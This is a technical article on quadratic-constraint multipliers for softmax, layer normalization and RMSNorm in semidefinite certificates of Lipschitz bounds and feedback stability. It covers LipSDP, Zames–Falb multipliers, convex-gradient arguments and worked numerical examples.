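# Multipliers for softmax, layer normalization and RMSNorm in semidefinite certificates

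## Quadratic constraints, multipliers and three layers that couple their coordinates

A semidefinite certificate is a proof, found by numerical optimization, that a system with nonlinear parts stays within a stated limit. For a neural network, the limit may be a Lipschitz bound, which caps how far the output can move when the input moves by a given amount. For a machine with a neural network in its control loop, the certificate usually proves stability, meaning that the machine settles at a resting state when there are no disturbances. The method keeps the linear parts of the system unchanged and replaces each nonlinear part with quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. Anything that follows from the inequalities therefore also holds for the real system.

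Each inequality has free weights, and the matrix that holds them is the multiplier. Finding a certificate means finding weights that satisfy a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix whose entries depend affinely on the unknowns to be positive or negative semidefinite. (A symmetric matrix S is negative semidefinite, written S ⪯ 0, if zᵀSz ≤ 0 for every vector z.) This problem is convex, so a solver can find the best weights as long as the matrix is not too large. Weights that satisfy the LMI prove the claim. If no such weights exist, the claim may still be true, because the inequalities allow more behaviour than the system has. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) describes the constrained system as one that "covers" the original.

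Commonly used multipliers are designed for elementwise nonlinearities, which apply a scalar function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces each negative coordinate with zero. Transformers also contain softmax, layer normalization and RMSNorm, in which each output coordinate depends on several input coordinates. The inequalities that the usual multipliers encode are false for these layers.

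### Constraints about a point, between two inputs and over time

A function F from m-dimensional vectors to m-dimensional vectors satisfies the quadratic constraint with multiplier M if

```
[v; F(v)]ᵀ M [v; F(v)] ≥ 0     for every input v,
```

where the semicolon stacks two vectors into one. This is the definition that Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, use to prove that a recurrent network returns to zero from any starting state. It compares every input with one fixed reference input, here zero, so it is a constraint about a point. For a single scalar function that fixes zero, has slopes between 0 and 1, and acts on every coordinate, they recall that the weights may even couple different coordinates. Any doubly hyperdominant matrix of weights will do, that is, any matrix with nonpositive off-diagonal entries and nonnegative row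 and column sums.

A Lipschitz bound needs more. It is a statement about any two inputs, so the constraint has to hold for the differences Δx and Δy between any two inputs and their outputs:

```
[Δx; Δy]ᵀ M [Δx; Δy] ≥ 0     for every pair of inputs.
```

This is an incremental constraint. If F(0) = 0, setting one of the two inputs to zero gives the constraint about zero. The converse fails. For example, the scalar function v·sin²(v) always lies between 0 and v, so it satisfies a constraint about zero, but its slope is unbounded above and below.

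Stability proofs often need incremental constraints too. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) point out that a network with nonzero biases can shift the loop's equilibrium or leave it without one, so there is no fixed reference point to measure from. They compare pairs of trajectories instead. Softmax has a milder form of this problem. In two dimensions it maps the zero vector to (0.5, 0.5), so any constraint centered on the zero input has to measure outputs from (0.5, 0.5).

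For a system that runs over time, one can also compare an input at one instant with an output at another. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) does this with a linear filter. The filter takes in the signals v and w = F(v) and puts out a signal r, and the constraint applies to a running sum:

```
r(0)ᵀ M r(0) + r(1)ᵀ M r(1) + … + r(K)ᵀ M r(K) ≥ 0     for every K.
```

In the filter of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, r(k) stacks the current and last N values of v and w. Without memory, r(k) is the pair (v(k), w(k)), and the IQC reduces to an ordinary quadratic constraint. The Zames–Falb multipliers, the best-known family for monotone nonlinearities, are dynamic multipliers, which use memory.

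How does such a sum prove stability? Let x(k) be the combined state of the linear system and the filter, and let V(x) = xᵀPx be an energy-like function with an unknown positive definite matrix P. The LMI, with P and M as unknowns, ensures that at every step

```
V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + r(k)ᵀ M r(k) ≤ −δ‖x(k)‖²
```

for some small δ > 0. Now add up all the steps. The energy differences collapse to the last value minus the first, and the sum of the r terms is nonnegative by the IQC, so δ times the sum of all ‖x(k)‖² is at most V(x(0)). An infinite sum of squares with a finite bound has terms that go to zero, so the state does as well. The nonlinearity itself appears nowhere in this argument. Only its constraint does, and if the constraint is false the conclusion is worthless.

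### The LipSDP inequality

The standard certificate for Lipschitz bounds is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced for feed-forward networks in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Its quadratic constraint comes from one fact about individual neurons.

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are slope-restricted on [0, 1]: for any two inputs, the difference quotient q = Δy/Δx lies between 0 and 1. A number q lies in that range exactly when q(1 − q) ≥ 0. Multiply by Δx², and the two-sided slope condition becomes one quadratic inequality,

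```
Δy (Δx − Δy) ≥ 0.
```

For slopes in [a, b] the same steps give (Δy − aΔx)(bΔx − Δy) ≥ 0. A layer of n neurons has n such inequalities. Each of them survives multiplication by a nonnegative weight, and so does their sum. With the weights t₁, …, tₙ on the diagonal of a matrix T, and a factor of 2 that keeps the matrix form tidy, the whole layer satisfies

```
2ΔyᵀT(Δx − Δy)  =  [Δx; Δy]ᵀ [ 0    T  ] [Δx; Δy]  ≥  0.
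                             [ T   −2T ]
```

T is a diagonal multiplier: one nonnegative weight per coordinate, no cross terms.

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where φ applies the activation function to each coordinate. LipSDP minimizes ρ over all ρ and all diagonal T ⪰ 0 that satisfy

```
[ −ρI       W₀ᵀT          ]
[ TW₀      −2T + W₁ᵀW₁    ]  ⪯  0.
```

To see that √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound, let Δh be the change in the hidden activations and multiply the matrix from both sides by the stacked vector (Δx, Δh). The result is

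```
−ρ‖Δx‖² + 2ΔhᵀT(W₀Δx − Δh) + ‖W₁Δh‖² ≤ 0.
```

The middle term is the layer's own constraint, with W₀Δx as the change in its input, so it is nonnegative. Dropping it leaves ‖W₁Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², where W₁Δh is the change in the network's output. The biases cancel in the differences.

LipSDP can give a tighter Lipschitz bound than the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. For example, the absolute value is a two-neuron network, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with W₀ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₁ = (1, 1). Both matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. With T = I and ρ = 1, the left-hand side of the LipSDP inequality becomes −(Δx − Δh₁ + Δh₂)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore proves a bound of 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

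For a deeper network, stack the input and all hidden activations into one long vector. Let A be the matrix that produces the inputs of all the neurons from that vector, let B be the matrix that picks out their outputs, and let W be the weight matrix of the last, linear layer. The inequality is then

```
[A; B]ᵀ [ 0    T  ] [A; B]  +  blockdiag(−ρI, 0, …, 0, WᵀW)  ⪯  0.
        [ T   −2T ]
```

The side of this LMI (the number of rows of the matrix that must be semidefinite) is the input dimension plus the total number of hidden neurons. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that the norm product corresponds to one feasible choice of weights, so the LipSDP optimum can never be worse than the norm product. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) distinguishes LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one weight per neuron, from LipSDP-Layer, which uses one weight per layer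 and needs less computation but loses some accuracy.

Fazlyab and colleagues also allowed weights that couple pairs of neurons, but Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) note in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that the lemma behind these weights is incorrect. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) therefore presents LipSDP with a diagonal T, for a general slope range.

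Pauli and colleagues replace LipSDP's block of zeros and T's with a general symmetric matrix X. The proof above still holds, because it requires only that the quadratic form be nonnegative for every pair of inputs. Any X with that property gives a valid Lipschitz bound for any activation function, whether it acts elementwise or couples its coordinates, so only X has to change when the layer does.

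### Softmax, layer normalization and RMSNorm

Softmax turns a vector of real numbers, the logits, into positive weights that sum to one:

```
softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).
```

In a transformer, softmax is part of attention. Each token has a score for every token it can attend to, and softmax turns these scores into the weights of an average. A multiplier for softmax deals only with this step from scores to weights. The scores are themselves products of two linear functions of the input, which is a separate obstacle. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that this product alone makes exact certification of an attention head NP-hard when the tokens vary in boxes.

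Softmax's denominator couples its coordinates. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, works from the matrix of partial derivatives, which is Diag(s) − ssᵀ for an output s. Its off-diagonal entries, −sᵢsⱼ, are always negative, so raising any one logit lowers every other output.

Layer normalization rescales a vector of d numbers to mean zero and variance (almost) one, and then applies a learned gain g and a learned bias b to each coordinate. In Ataei's notation,

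```
LN(x) = g ⊙ Px / √(‖Px‖²/d + ε) + b,        P = I − (1/d)11ᵀ.
```

Here ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, 1 is the vector of ones, P is the centring projection (it subtracts the mean from every coordinate), and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the centring was dispensable and left it out:

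```
RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε).
```

In their experiments, RMSNorm performed comparably to layer normalization and cut running time by 7% to 64%. Both are widely used. In *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) list the GPT models and the vision transformer ViT as using layer normalization, and T5, Gopher, Chinchilla and LLaMA as using RMSNorm. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) lists the more recent open-weight model Qwen3 as also using RMSNorm.

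### Moving gain, bias and centring into the linear maps

These two formulas differ mostly by linear maps. A certificate treats linear maps exactly, so it helps to move them out of the layer before looking for multipliers.

Gain and bias go downstream. Let u be the normalized vector before gain and bias, and let the next linear map have weights W and bias c. Then

```
W(g ⊙ u + b) + c = (W·diag(g))u + (Wb + c),
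```

which is again a linear map with a bias. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (2024) merges the gain of RMSNorm into the following layer in this way to save memory in training. In attention the next maps are the ones that produce queries, keys and values, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) absorbs the gain into those. With ε left out, RMSNorm followed by attention is then the same as projecting each token onto a sphere and applying attention with different parameters. If a skip connection also reads the normalized vector, that connection needs the factor diag(g) too, but it is linear as well. For an incremental constraint the bias does not matter at all, since it drops out of every difference.

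The centring step of layer normalization can be moved into the preceding linear map. If the layer's input is x = Ah + c, then Px = (PA)h + Pc, so replacing the weights with PA and the bias with Pc gives a vector with mean zero, for which layer normalization and RMSNorm coincide. Jiang and colleagues apply this to a whole transformer of the common "pre-norm" type, in which every block normalizes its input and adds its output back to a running vector. A sum of mean-zero vectors has mean zero, so it is enough to centre the initial vector and the last linear map of every block. RMSNorm can then replace each layer normalization without changing what the network computes.

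Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, work out when this is possible in an arbitrary network. They trace the layer's input backwards. Additions and multiplications by a constant preserve a zero mean, and a linear layer can produce one. The argument generally fails if the path contains a ReLU, a softmax or a concatenation. They want faster inference, so they avoid leaving any extra operation in the network. A certificate can include one. Where a ReLU feeds directly into a layer normalization, P can be a separate linear map between the two, and it enters the matrix A of the LMI like any other linear map.

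Two other published ways of folding are less useful here. *LLM Inference Acceleration via Efficient Operation Fusion* (2025) folds both centring and gain into the next linear map and computes the denominator on separate hardware. This is exact, but the denominator still depends on the centred vector, so the nonlinear part still includes the centring. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole layer as one matrix by holding the standard deviation constant. This is correct for a single input, but a Lipschitz bound compares two inputs, which usually have different standard deviations.

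With the linear pieces gone, both normalizations have the same core, a vector divided by its regularized root mean square:

```
N(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε).
```

The one remaining difference is that after a centring step N receives only vectors with mean zero.

### Where one weight per coordinate fails

The diagonal constraint is Σᵢ 2tᵢΔyᵢ(Δxᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0 for every choice of nonnegative weights tᵢ. Setting all the weights but one to zero shows that an output coordinate cannot change unless its own input coordinate does.

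Softmax violates this constraint. For the logits (0, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs are (0.5, 0.5) and about (0.269, 0.731). The first logit is the same in both cases, but the first output falls by about 0.231. Weight 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second gives 2 · (−0.231) · (0 + 0.231) ≈ −0.107, but the constraint requires a nonnegative number.

This can invalidate a certificate entirely. Suppose a network takes a single number x, applies softmax to the logits (0, x), and returns the first output. In LipSDP terms, W₀ = (0, 1)ᵀ and W₁ = (1, 0). With multiplier weights ½ and 0 and with ρ = 0, every entry of the LipSDP matrix is zero, so the LMI holds. This would certify that the network is constant, but its output falls by 0.231 as x goes from 0 to 1.

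The constraint fails for softmax because it allows the coordinates to have different weights. Steepness is not the cause, since Nair proves that softmax shrinks distances by at least half, which gives it a smaller Lipschitz constant than ReLU. Adding the same constant c to all logits of one of the two inputs leaves both outputs unchanged but changes the left-hand side of the constraint by 2c·Σᵢ tᵢΔyᵢ. Since c can be arbitrarily large with either sign, that sum must be zero for every pair of inputs. The output changes of softmax always sum to zero and are otherwise unrestricted in direction, so all the weights must be equal. With weights 1 and 1, the pair of inputs above gives +0.249, which satisfies the constraint. Fazlyab and colleagues gave softmax a multiplier of this kind, with one scalar weight for the whole vector. In the small network, this multiplier yields the valid Lipschitz bound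 ½. The true constant is ¼, and the same calculation returns exactly ¼ if Nair's slope range [0, ½] replaces [0, 1].

RMSNorm with ε = 0 maps the inputs (3, 4) and (3, 0), whose root mean squares are 3.536 and 2.121, to (0.849, 1.131) and (1.414, 0). The first coordinate is 3 in both inputs, but its output rises by 0.566 from the first to the second. With weight on that coordinate alone, the constraint evaluates to −0.64. Changing the slope range cannot remove this violation, because a and b multiply Δx₁, which is zero. Using a realistic ε such as 10⁻⁵ changes these values only in distant decimal places.

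The same failure occurs in layer normalization, but showing it takes three coordinates. A centred vector in two dimensions has the form (a, −a), and normalizing it with ε = 0 leaves only the signs of its coordinates. In three dimensions, the centred vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, −3, 2) share their first coordinate, but their first outputs are 1.225 and 0.463.

For RMSNorm on unrestricted vectors, the constraint again holds only if the weights are equal. Scaling up a large input hardly changes its output y, but its contribution to Δx grows without limit. In that limit, the constraint can hold only if yᵀTy ≥ y′ᵀTy for every other output y′ of the same length. Ty must then be parallel to y for every y, and a diagonal matrix T with this property is a multiple of the identity.

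So a layer with 768 coordinates, the width of GPT-2 small, goes from 768 adjustable weights to one. The literature offers four ways to recover some of that freedom or get good results without it. The first treats the layer as the gradient of a convex function and uses the known multipliers for such gradients. The second builds multipliers from identities that the layer satisfies exactly, such as the fact that softmax outputs sum to one. The third leaves every entry of the multiplier free, requiring only that the constraint be true. The fourth splits the layer into scalar operations or lifts it into a larger conic program.

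These approaches differ in the claims their multipliers support and in the size of the LMI. A multiplier class that is valid about a single point can prove that a loop converges to that point, but a Lipschitz bound needs the class to be valid between any two inputs, and it may not be. The twelve blocks of GPT-2 small contain 24 layer normalizations of 768 coordinates each. In the LipSDP layout, these alone add 18,432 rows per token to the LMI, before any approach adds its own variables.

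## First view: treat the layer as the gradient of a convex function

With a single weight for a whole softmax or normalization layer, there is almost nothing to optimize within one instant. If the layer runs repeatedly, as in a feedback loop, weights can couple different instants. Zames–Falb multipliers do this for monotone functions. O'Shea proposed them in 1966, and Zames and Falb treated them rigorously in 1968 (Carrasco, Turner and Heath, 2016, *Zames–Falb multipliers for absolute stability*).

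Take a monotone scalar function φ with φ(0) = 0, and a filter with weights h(τ) whose absolute values sum to less than one. For every input signal x of finite energy,

```
Σₜ φ(x(t))ᵀ x(t)  ≥  Σₜ φ(x(t))ᵀ (h∗x)(t),      (h∗x)(t) = Σ_τ h(τ) x(t−τ),
```

provided that φ is odd or no weight h(τ) is negative. (The transpose does nothing for scalars, but the same formula will serve for vectors.) The output correlates at least as well with the current input as with any such blend of earlier and later inputs.

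### The condition that vector functions need

Zames and Falb conjectured that their result also holds for vector functions that are bounded and monotone, where monotone means (φ(x) − φ(x′))ᵀ(x − x′) ≥ 0 for all pairs of inputs. Safonov and Kulkarni (2000), in *Zames-Falb multipliers for MIMO nonlinearities*, showed that this is true only under a further restriction, and that it is enough for either the function to be the gradient of a convex function or the multiplier to be a real-valued function of frequency.

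Without either restriction, the inequality can fail, as a rotation of the plane by 60° shows. The rotation is monotone, because a vector and its rotated copy have inner product ½‖x‖². Suppose the input is three unit vectors in a row, each the rotated copy of the one before, and zero at all other times. The first two outputs then equal the inputs that follow them, and the third output is followed by a zero input. The inner products of outputs with current inputs add up to 3 · ½ = 1.5, while those with the next inputs add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A filter with the single weight 0.9 on the next input therefore gives 1.8 on the right-hand side of the inequality and 1.5 on the left.

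A filter that is symmetric in time, h(τ) = h(−τ), has a real-valued frequency response, and for such filters with nonnegative weights monotonicity alone is enough. Apply it to the pair x(t) and x(t+τ), sum over t and expand the product. The result is

```
2 Σₜ φ(x(t))ᵀx(t)  ≥  Σₜ φ(x(t))ᵀ( x(t+τ) + x(t−τ) ).
```

In the rotation example, the right-hand side is 2 − 1 = 1 and the left-hand side is 3. But symmetry gives up half of the filter, and with it the ability to shift phase, which is often the reason for using a dynamic multiplier.

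The whole filter can be kept under the gradient condition, which can also be stated in terms of closed chains of inputs. A function φ is cyclically monotone if, for every chain x₁, …, x_k that returns to x₁, the products φ(xⱼ)ᵀ(xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ) add up to at most zero. By a theorem of Rockafellar, restated in *Relaxation systems and cyclic monotonicity* (2023), a continuous function is maximal cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a closed convex function. The 60° rotation fails this condition on the chain made of zero and the three unit vectors, where the sum is +½. For a differentiable function on the whole space, an easier test is whether its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric and positive semidefinite everywhere. The rotation also fails this test because its matrix is not symmetric.

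### Heath and Wills's proof

Heath and Wills wrote out the vector case in full in *Zames-Falb multipliers for quadratic programming* (2005). They were interested in model predictive control, in which a controller solves a quadratic program at every time step. The map from the program's data to its solution is a coupled nonlinearity, like softmax.

Let φ be the gradient of a convex function Φ with Φ(0) = 0, and suppose φ(0) = 0 and ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖ for some constant c. A convex function lies above its tangent planes, so for any two points a and b

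```
Φ(b) − Φ(a) ≤ (b − a)ᵀφ(b).
```

Set b = x(t) and a = x(t+τ), and sum over all t. Shifting a signal in time does not change the sum of Φ over it, and that sum is finite because Φ(x) is at most c‖x‖²/2. The left-hand side therefore cancels, which leaves

```
Σₜ x(t+τ)ᵀφ(x(t))  ≤  Σₜ x(t)ᵀφ(x(t))      for every shift τ.
```

If φ is odd, then Φ(−x) = Φ(x), and setting a = −x(t+τ) gives the same bound for the negative of the left-hand side. So for odd φ, the right-hand side bounds the absolute value of the shifted sum.

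For a filter h, the sum of φ(x)ᵀ(h∗x) is a sum of shifted correlations weighted by h(τ). No shifted correlation exceeds the unshifted one, so the total cannot exceed it either if the weights are nonnegative and add up to less than one. If some weights are negative, the argument requires the bound on the absolute value of the shifted correlations, and hence an odd φ.

So far only monotonicity has entered, with no upper limit on the slope. For a slope range [α, β] with a little room to spare at the upper end, Heath and Wills change variables. They treat βx − φ(x) as the input and φ(x) − αx as the output, and show that the map from one to the other is again bounded, monotone and the gradient of a convex function. The first result then applies to the new pair:

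```
Σₜ (φ(x) − αx)ᵀ(βx − φ(x))  ≥  Σₜ (φ(x) − αx)ᵀ( h∗(βx − φ(x)) ).
```

For a fixed signal and filter both sides are continuous in β, so the inequality survives when the spare room shrinks to zero.

To use the inequality in an LMI, they write it as an IQC in the frequency domain. Let H be the Fourier transform of h and H* its complex conjugate. For monotone φ without a slope limit, and for slopes in [α, β], the multipliers are

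```
[    0       (1−H*)I ]          [   −αβ(2−H−H*)I          (α(1−H) + β(1−H*))I ]
[ (1−H)I        0    ]          [ (α(1−H*) + β(1−H))I        −(2−H−H*)I        ]
```

Every block is a scalar function of frequency times the identity. With H = 0 and α = 0, the second matrix reduces to the single-weight multiplier that Fazlyab and colleagues derived for softmax, here with β as the upper slope. The filter lets the multiplier vary with frequency, in the same way for every coordinate.

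For a linear system with transfer matrix G, the loop is stable if the quadratic form of the multiplier, evaluated on the pair (Gw, w), is negative with some margin at every frequency. The weights of h enter this condition linearly, so the search for them is convex. If h has finitely many nonzero weights, the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns the condition over all frequencies into one LMI. In *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers*, Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018) found such searches effective even for long filters.

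The energy argument of the previous section needs a slightly stronger condition, that a running sum is nonnegative at every time K. A filter with nonnegative weights only on past inputs satisfies this automatically when the slope has no upper limit. Summing the differences Φ(x(t)) − Φ(x(t−τ)) up to time K leaves the last τ values of Φ, which are nonnegative because Φ has its minimum at zero. For the general case, Scherer (2022), in *Dissipativity, Convexity and Tight O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers for Safety Guarantees*, parametrizes IQCs with a terminal cost, an extra quadratic term in the final state of the filter.

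Heath and Wills warn that the Zames–Falb criterion does not guarantee that the map from disturbances to responses is continuous. The proof compares a signal with a shifted copy of itself, both measured relative to a constant reference. This argument does not apply to the difference between two time-varying signals, so a filter found this way gives no Lipschitz bound.

### Softmax

Softmax is the gradient of the log-sum-exp function, log(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)), as one differentiation confirms. Its matrix of partial derivatives, Diag(s) − ssᵀ, is symmetric. For any vector z,

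```
zᵀ(Diag(s) − ssᵀ)z  =  Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ² − (Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ)²,
```

which is the variance of a random number that takes the value zᵢ with probability sᵢ. A variance is never negative, so log-sum-exp is convex. It is also at most a quarter of the squared distance between the largest and the smallest value, and that quarter is at most ½‖z‖². The slopes of softmax therefore lie in [0, ½]. Nair states the matching incremental inequality, ΔyᵀΔx ≥ 2‖Δy‖², and proves that no smaller upper slope is possible: softmax comes arbitrarily close to ½ when two entries share nearly all of the weight. If an inverse temperature λ multiplies the logits, the range becomes [0, λ/2].

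The theorem also needs φ(0) = 0, but softmax maps the zero vector to 1/n in every coordinate, so we subtract 1/n from each output. This changes the potential only by a linear term and a constant, so the potential stays convex and the slope range does not change. The subtracted 1/n becomes a bias in the linear part of the system. Similarly, softmax(x* + x) − softmax(x*) centres the function on any other resting input x*.

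The shifted softmax is odd for two logits but not for three or more. For example, its first output is 0.576 at (3, 0, 0) and −0.309 at (−3, 0, 0). Without oddness, the theorem allows only nonnegative filter weights, and a negative weight can break the inequality. Suppose the logits alternate between (3, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0) in a long burst. Over each pair of instants, the products of outputs with current inputs add up to 3.03, and the products with the previous inputs add up to −3.28. A filter with the single weight −0.95 on the previous input makes the right-hand side 3.11, which exceeds 3.03. Carrasco, Heath and colleagues mention special multipliers for "quasi-odd" scalar functions, so some negative weights may be admissible for softmax as well, but nobody seems to have worked out which.

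### The normalization layers

The common core of RMSNorm and layer normalization, N(x) = x/√(‖x‖²/d + ε), is also a gradient. Its potential is

```
Φ(x) = d·√(‖x‖²/d + ε),
```

a scaled Euclidean norm with the sharp tip at zero rounded off by ε. Write r for the square root. The matrix of partial derivatives is I/r − xxᵀ/(d·r³), with eigenvalue 1/r in every direction perpendicular to x and ε/r³ in the direction of x. Both are positive and neither exceeds 1/r. Since r is at least √ε, the slopes of N lie in [0, 1/√ε].

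N is odd and maps zero to zero, so the filter weights may have either sign. In that respect the normalization layers are easier to handle than softmax.

This view requires removing the gain first. A gain g multiplies the entry in row i and column j of the derivative matrix by gᵢ, so unless all gains are equal, the matrix is no longer symmetric and RMSNorm with its gain is not a gradient. Centring does not cause this problem. The function N(Px), where P subtracts the mean, is the gradient of Φ(Px), because N(Px) already has mean zero and applying P again leaves it unchanged. A certificate can therefore leave the centring inside the layer or move it into the preceding linear map, and the slope range is the same.

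The size of that range is a problem. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the upper slope is 316, and N attains it at x = 0. A certificate has to allow for a layer that amplifies small signals 316 times, even though the layer may never receive an input near zero in a trained network.

### An exact identity for RMSNorm

For inputs away from zero, a much better slope bound follows from an identity. Set ε = 0, write rms x for ‖x‖/√d, and let y and y′ be the outputs for x and x′. Every output has squared norm d. The potential is now Φ(x) = d·rms x, and its height above the tangent plane at x is

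```
Φ(x′) − Φ(x) − yᵀ(x′ − x)  =  rms x′ · (d − yᵀy′)  =  ½ rms x′ · ‖y − y′‖².
```

Convexity says only that this height is nonnegative. Exchange the roles of x and x′, add the two equations, and the potentials cancel:

```
ΔyᵀΔx = ½(rms x + rms x′)‖Δy‖².
```

We can check this with the inputs (3, 4) and (3, 0), which violated the diagonal constraint earlier. Here Δx = (0, 4) and Δy = (−0.566, 1.131), so the left-hand side is 4 · 1.131 = 4.53. The two root mean squares average 2.828, and ‖Δy‖² = 1.6, so the right-hand side is also 2.828 · 1.6 = 4.53.

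If both inputs have root mean square at least m, the identity gives ΔyᵀΔx ≥ m‖Δy‖², which is the slope restriction on [0, 1/m]. For m = 1, the upper slope falls from 316 to 1. The smallest valid upper slope is 1/m, because for opposite inputs x and −x with root mean square exactly m, the output difference is 1/m times the input difference. A bound on the derivatives would give this result less directly, because the straight line from x to −x passes through zero, where the derivative is largest, while the identity involves only the two endpoints.

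The result still holds when ε is positive. If r and r′ denote the regularized root mean squares, the identity becomes the inequality ΔyᵀΔx ≥ ½(r + r′)‖Δy‖², so the upper slope is at most 1/√(m² + ε). The better slope also applies to Zames–Falb filters. Keeping the term ½ rms x′·‖Δy‖² in Heath and Wills's summation over time, instead of dropping it, gives their slope-restricted inequality with α = 0 and β = 1/m for nonnegative weights.

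The lower bound m has to come from elsewhere, such as an interval bound on the layer's input, and the certificate then covers only inputs that satisfy the bound. Feedback loops add a second restriction. The core N is odd about zero, but if the normalization layer's input is zero at the loop's equilibrium, no positive m exists. If the equilibrium input is some other x*, the relevant function is N(x* + x) − N(x*), which is not odd. The certificate can therefore use filter weights of either sign, which require an odd function, or the small slope, which requires a positive m, but not both.

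### One layer repeated over many tokens

The same argument works when copies of a layer act in parallel rather than at successive times, as when a transformer applies the same normalization to every token. Let x₁, …, x_N be the inputs, yᵢ = φ(xᵢ) the outputs, and M an N×N matrix of weights. We want to know which M guarantee that the sum of Mᵢⱼ yᵢᵀxⱼ over all i and j is nonnegative.

Suppose the off-diagonal entries of M are nonpositive, and let ρᵢ be the sum of row i. Then

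```
Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ yᵢᵀxⱼ  =  Σᵢ ρᵢ yᵢᵀxᵢ  +  Σ_{i≠j} |Mᵢⱼ| yᵢᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ).
```

By convexity yᵢᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ Φ(xᵢ) − Φ(xⱼ), and also yᵢᵀxᵢ ≥ Φ(xᵢ). If the row sums are nonnegative, both facts can go into the formula. Collecting everything that multiplies Φ(x_k) gives the diagonal entry M_kk minus the absolute values of the other entries in column k, which is exactly the sum of column k. The total is therefore at least

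```
Σ_k (sum of column k)·Φ(x_k),
```

and this is nonnegative if the column sums are. M may thus be any doubly hyperdominant matrix, and the multiplier is M ⊗ I, in which each entry of M multiplies a d×d identity matrix. For slopes in [0, β], Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, use the block form

```
[    0              Mᵀ ⊗ I         ]
[  M ⊗ I     −(1/β)(M + Mᵀ) ⊗ I     ]
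```

A Zames–Falb filter with nonnegative weights is the special case in which the copies are taken at successive instants. Its matrix has 1 − h(0) on the main diagonal and −h(τ) on the other diagonals. For odd functions such as N, the off-diagonal entries may have either sign if the matrix is diagonally dominant. This means that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and likewise in its column. The proof is the same, with −xⱼ in place of xⱼ where needed.

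*Finite Step Performance of First-order Methods Using Interpolation Conditions Without Function Evaluations* (2020) derives these matrices from cyclic monotonicity. Each permutation of the N points gives one cyclic constraint, so there are N! constraints, or 3,628,800 for ten points. The nonnegative combinations of these constraints are exactly the doubly hyperdominant matrices with zero row and column sums, so for ten points, the 100 entries of one matrix replace all the constraints.

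The copies can belong to different layers. Once the gains have been moved into the linear maps, N depends only on the width d and on ε, so the 24 layer normalizations in the blocks of GPT-2 small are copies of one function. A single matrix M can couple all of them, for all tokens. Softmax also has no parameters of its own, so its rows in different heads and blocks are copies of each other when they have the same number of logits.

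That last condition often fails. In a causal transformer, as in Ataei's formulation, the query at position i attends only to positions up to i, so its row has i logits. Rows of different lengths are different functions, and the product yᵢᵀxⱼ is undefined for them. Padding the short rows with very negative logits makes the lengths equal, but a constraint about zero then uses as its reference point an input that the padded rows never take. Rows can still be coupled across heads and blocks at the same position, and across all positions in an encoder without a causal mask.

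Repetition also fails when the copies have different resting inputs, because measured from those inputs they are no longer the same function. Suppose two ReLUs have resting inputs 1 and −3. If the first input rises by 1 and the second by 2, the first output rises by 1 and the second does not change. The doubly hyperdominant matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere then gives (1 − 0)(1 − 2) = −1, which violates the requirement that the value be nonnegative. Tokens in a trained transformer normally differ from one another, so M can couple only copies that share a resting input.

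### How much more convexity can give

Three papers by Safonov and co-authors show that these classes cannot be enlarged. Kulkarni and Safonov (2002), in *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities*, derived the largest class of time-invariant multipliers for repeated scalar functions. *Stability multipliers for MIMO monotone nonlinearities* (2003) gives the largest class for nonlinearities made up of several vector-valued blocks. Mancera and Safonov (2005), in *All stability multipliers for repeated MIMO nonlinearities*, treated repeated vector functions, which is the case of one layer applied to many tokens. "Largest" here refers to multipliers of the form above with no slope limit and with zeros in both diagonal blocks. Of these, only the doubly hyperdominant matrices are valid.

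An off-diagonal entry M₁₂ cannot be positive. To see why, suppose it is, and let φ be a monotone scalar function that is zero for negative inputs and rises steeply to 1 just above zero. Choose x₁ slightly positive with output 1, and x₂ very negative with output 0. The sum is then M₁₁x₁ + M₁₂x₂, which becomes negative as x₂ decreases. Convexity therefore gives no matrices of this form beyond the N×N ones derived above.

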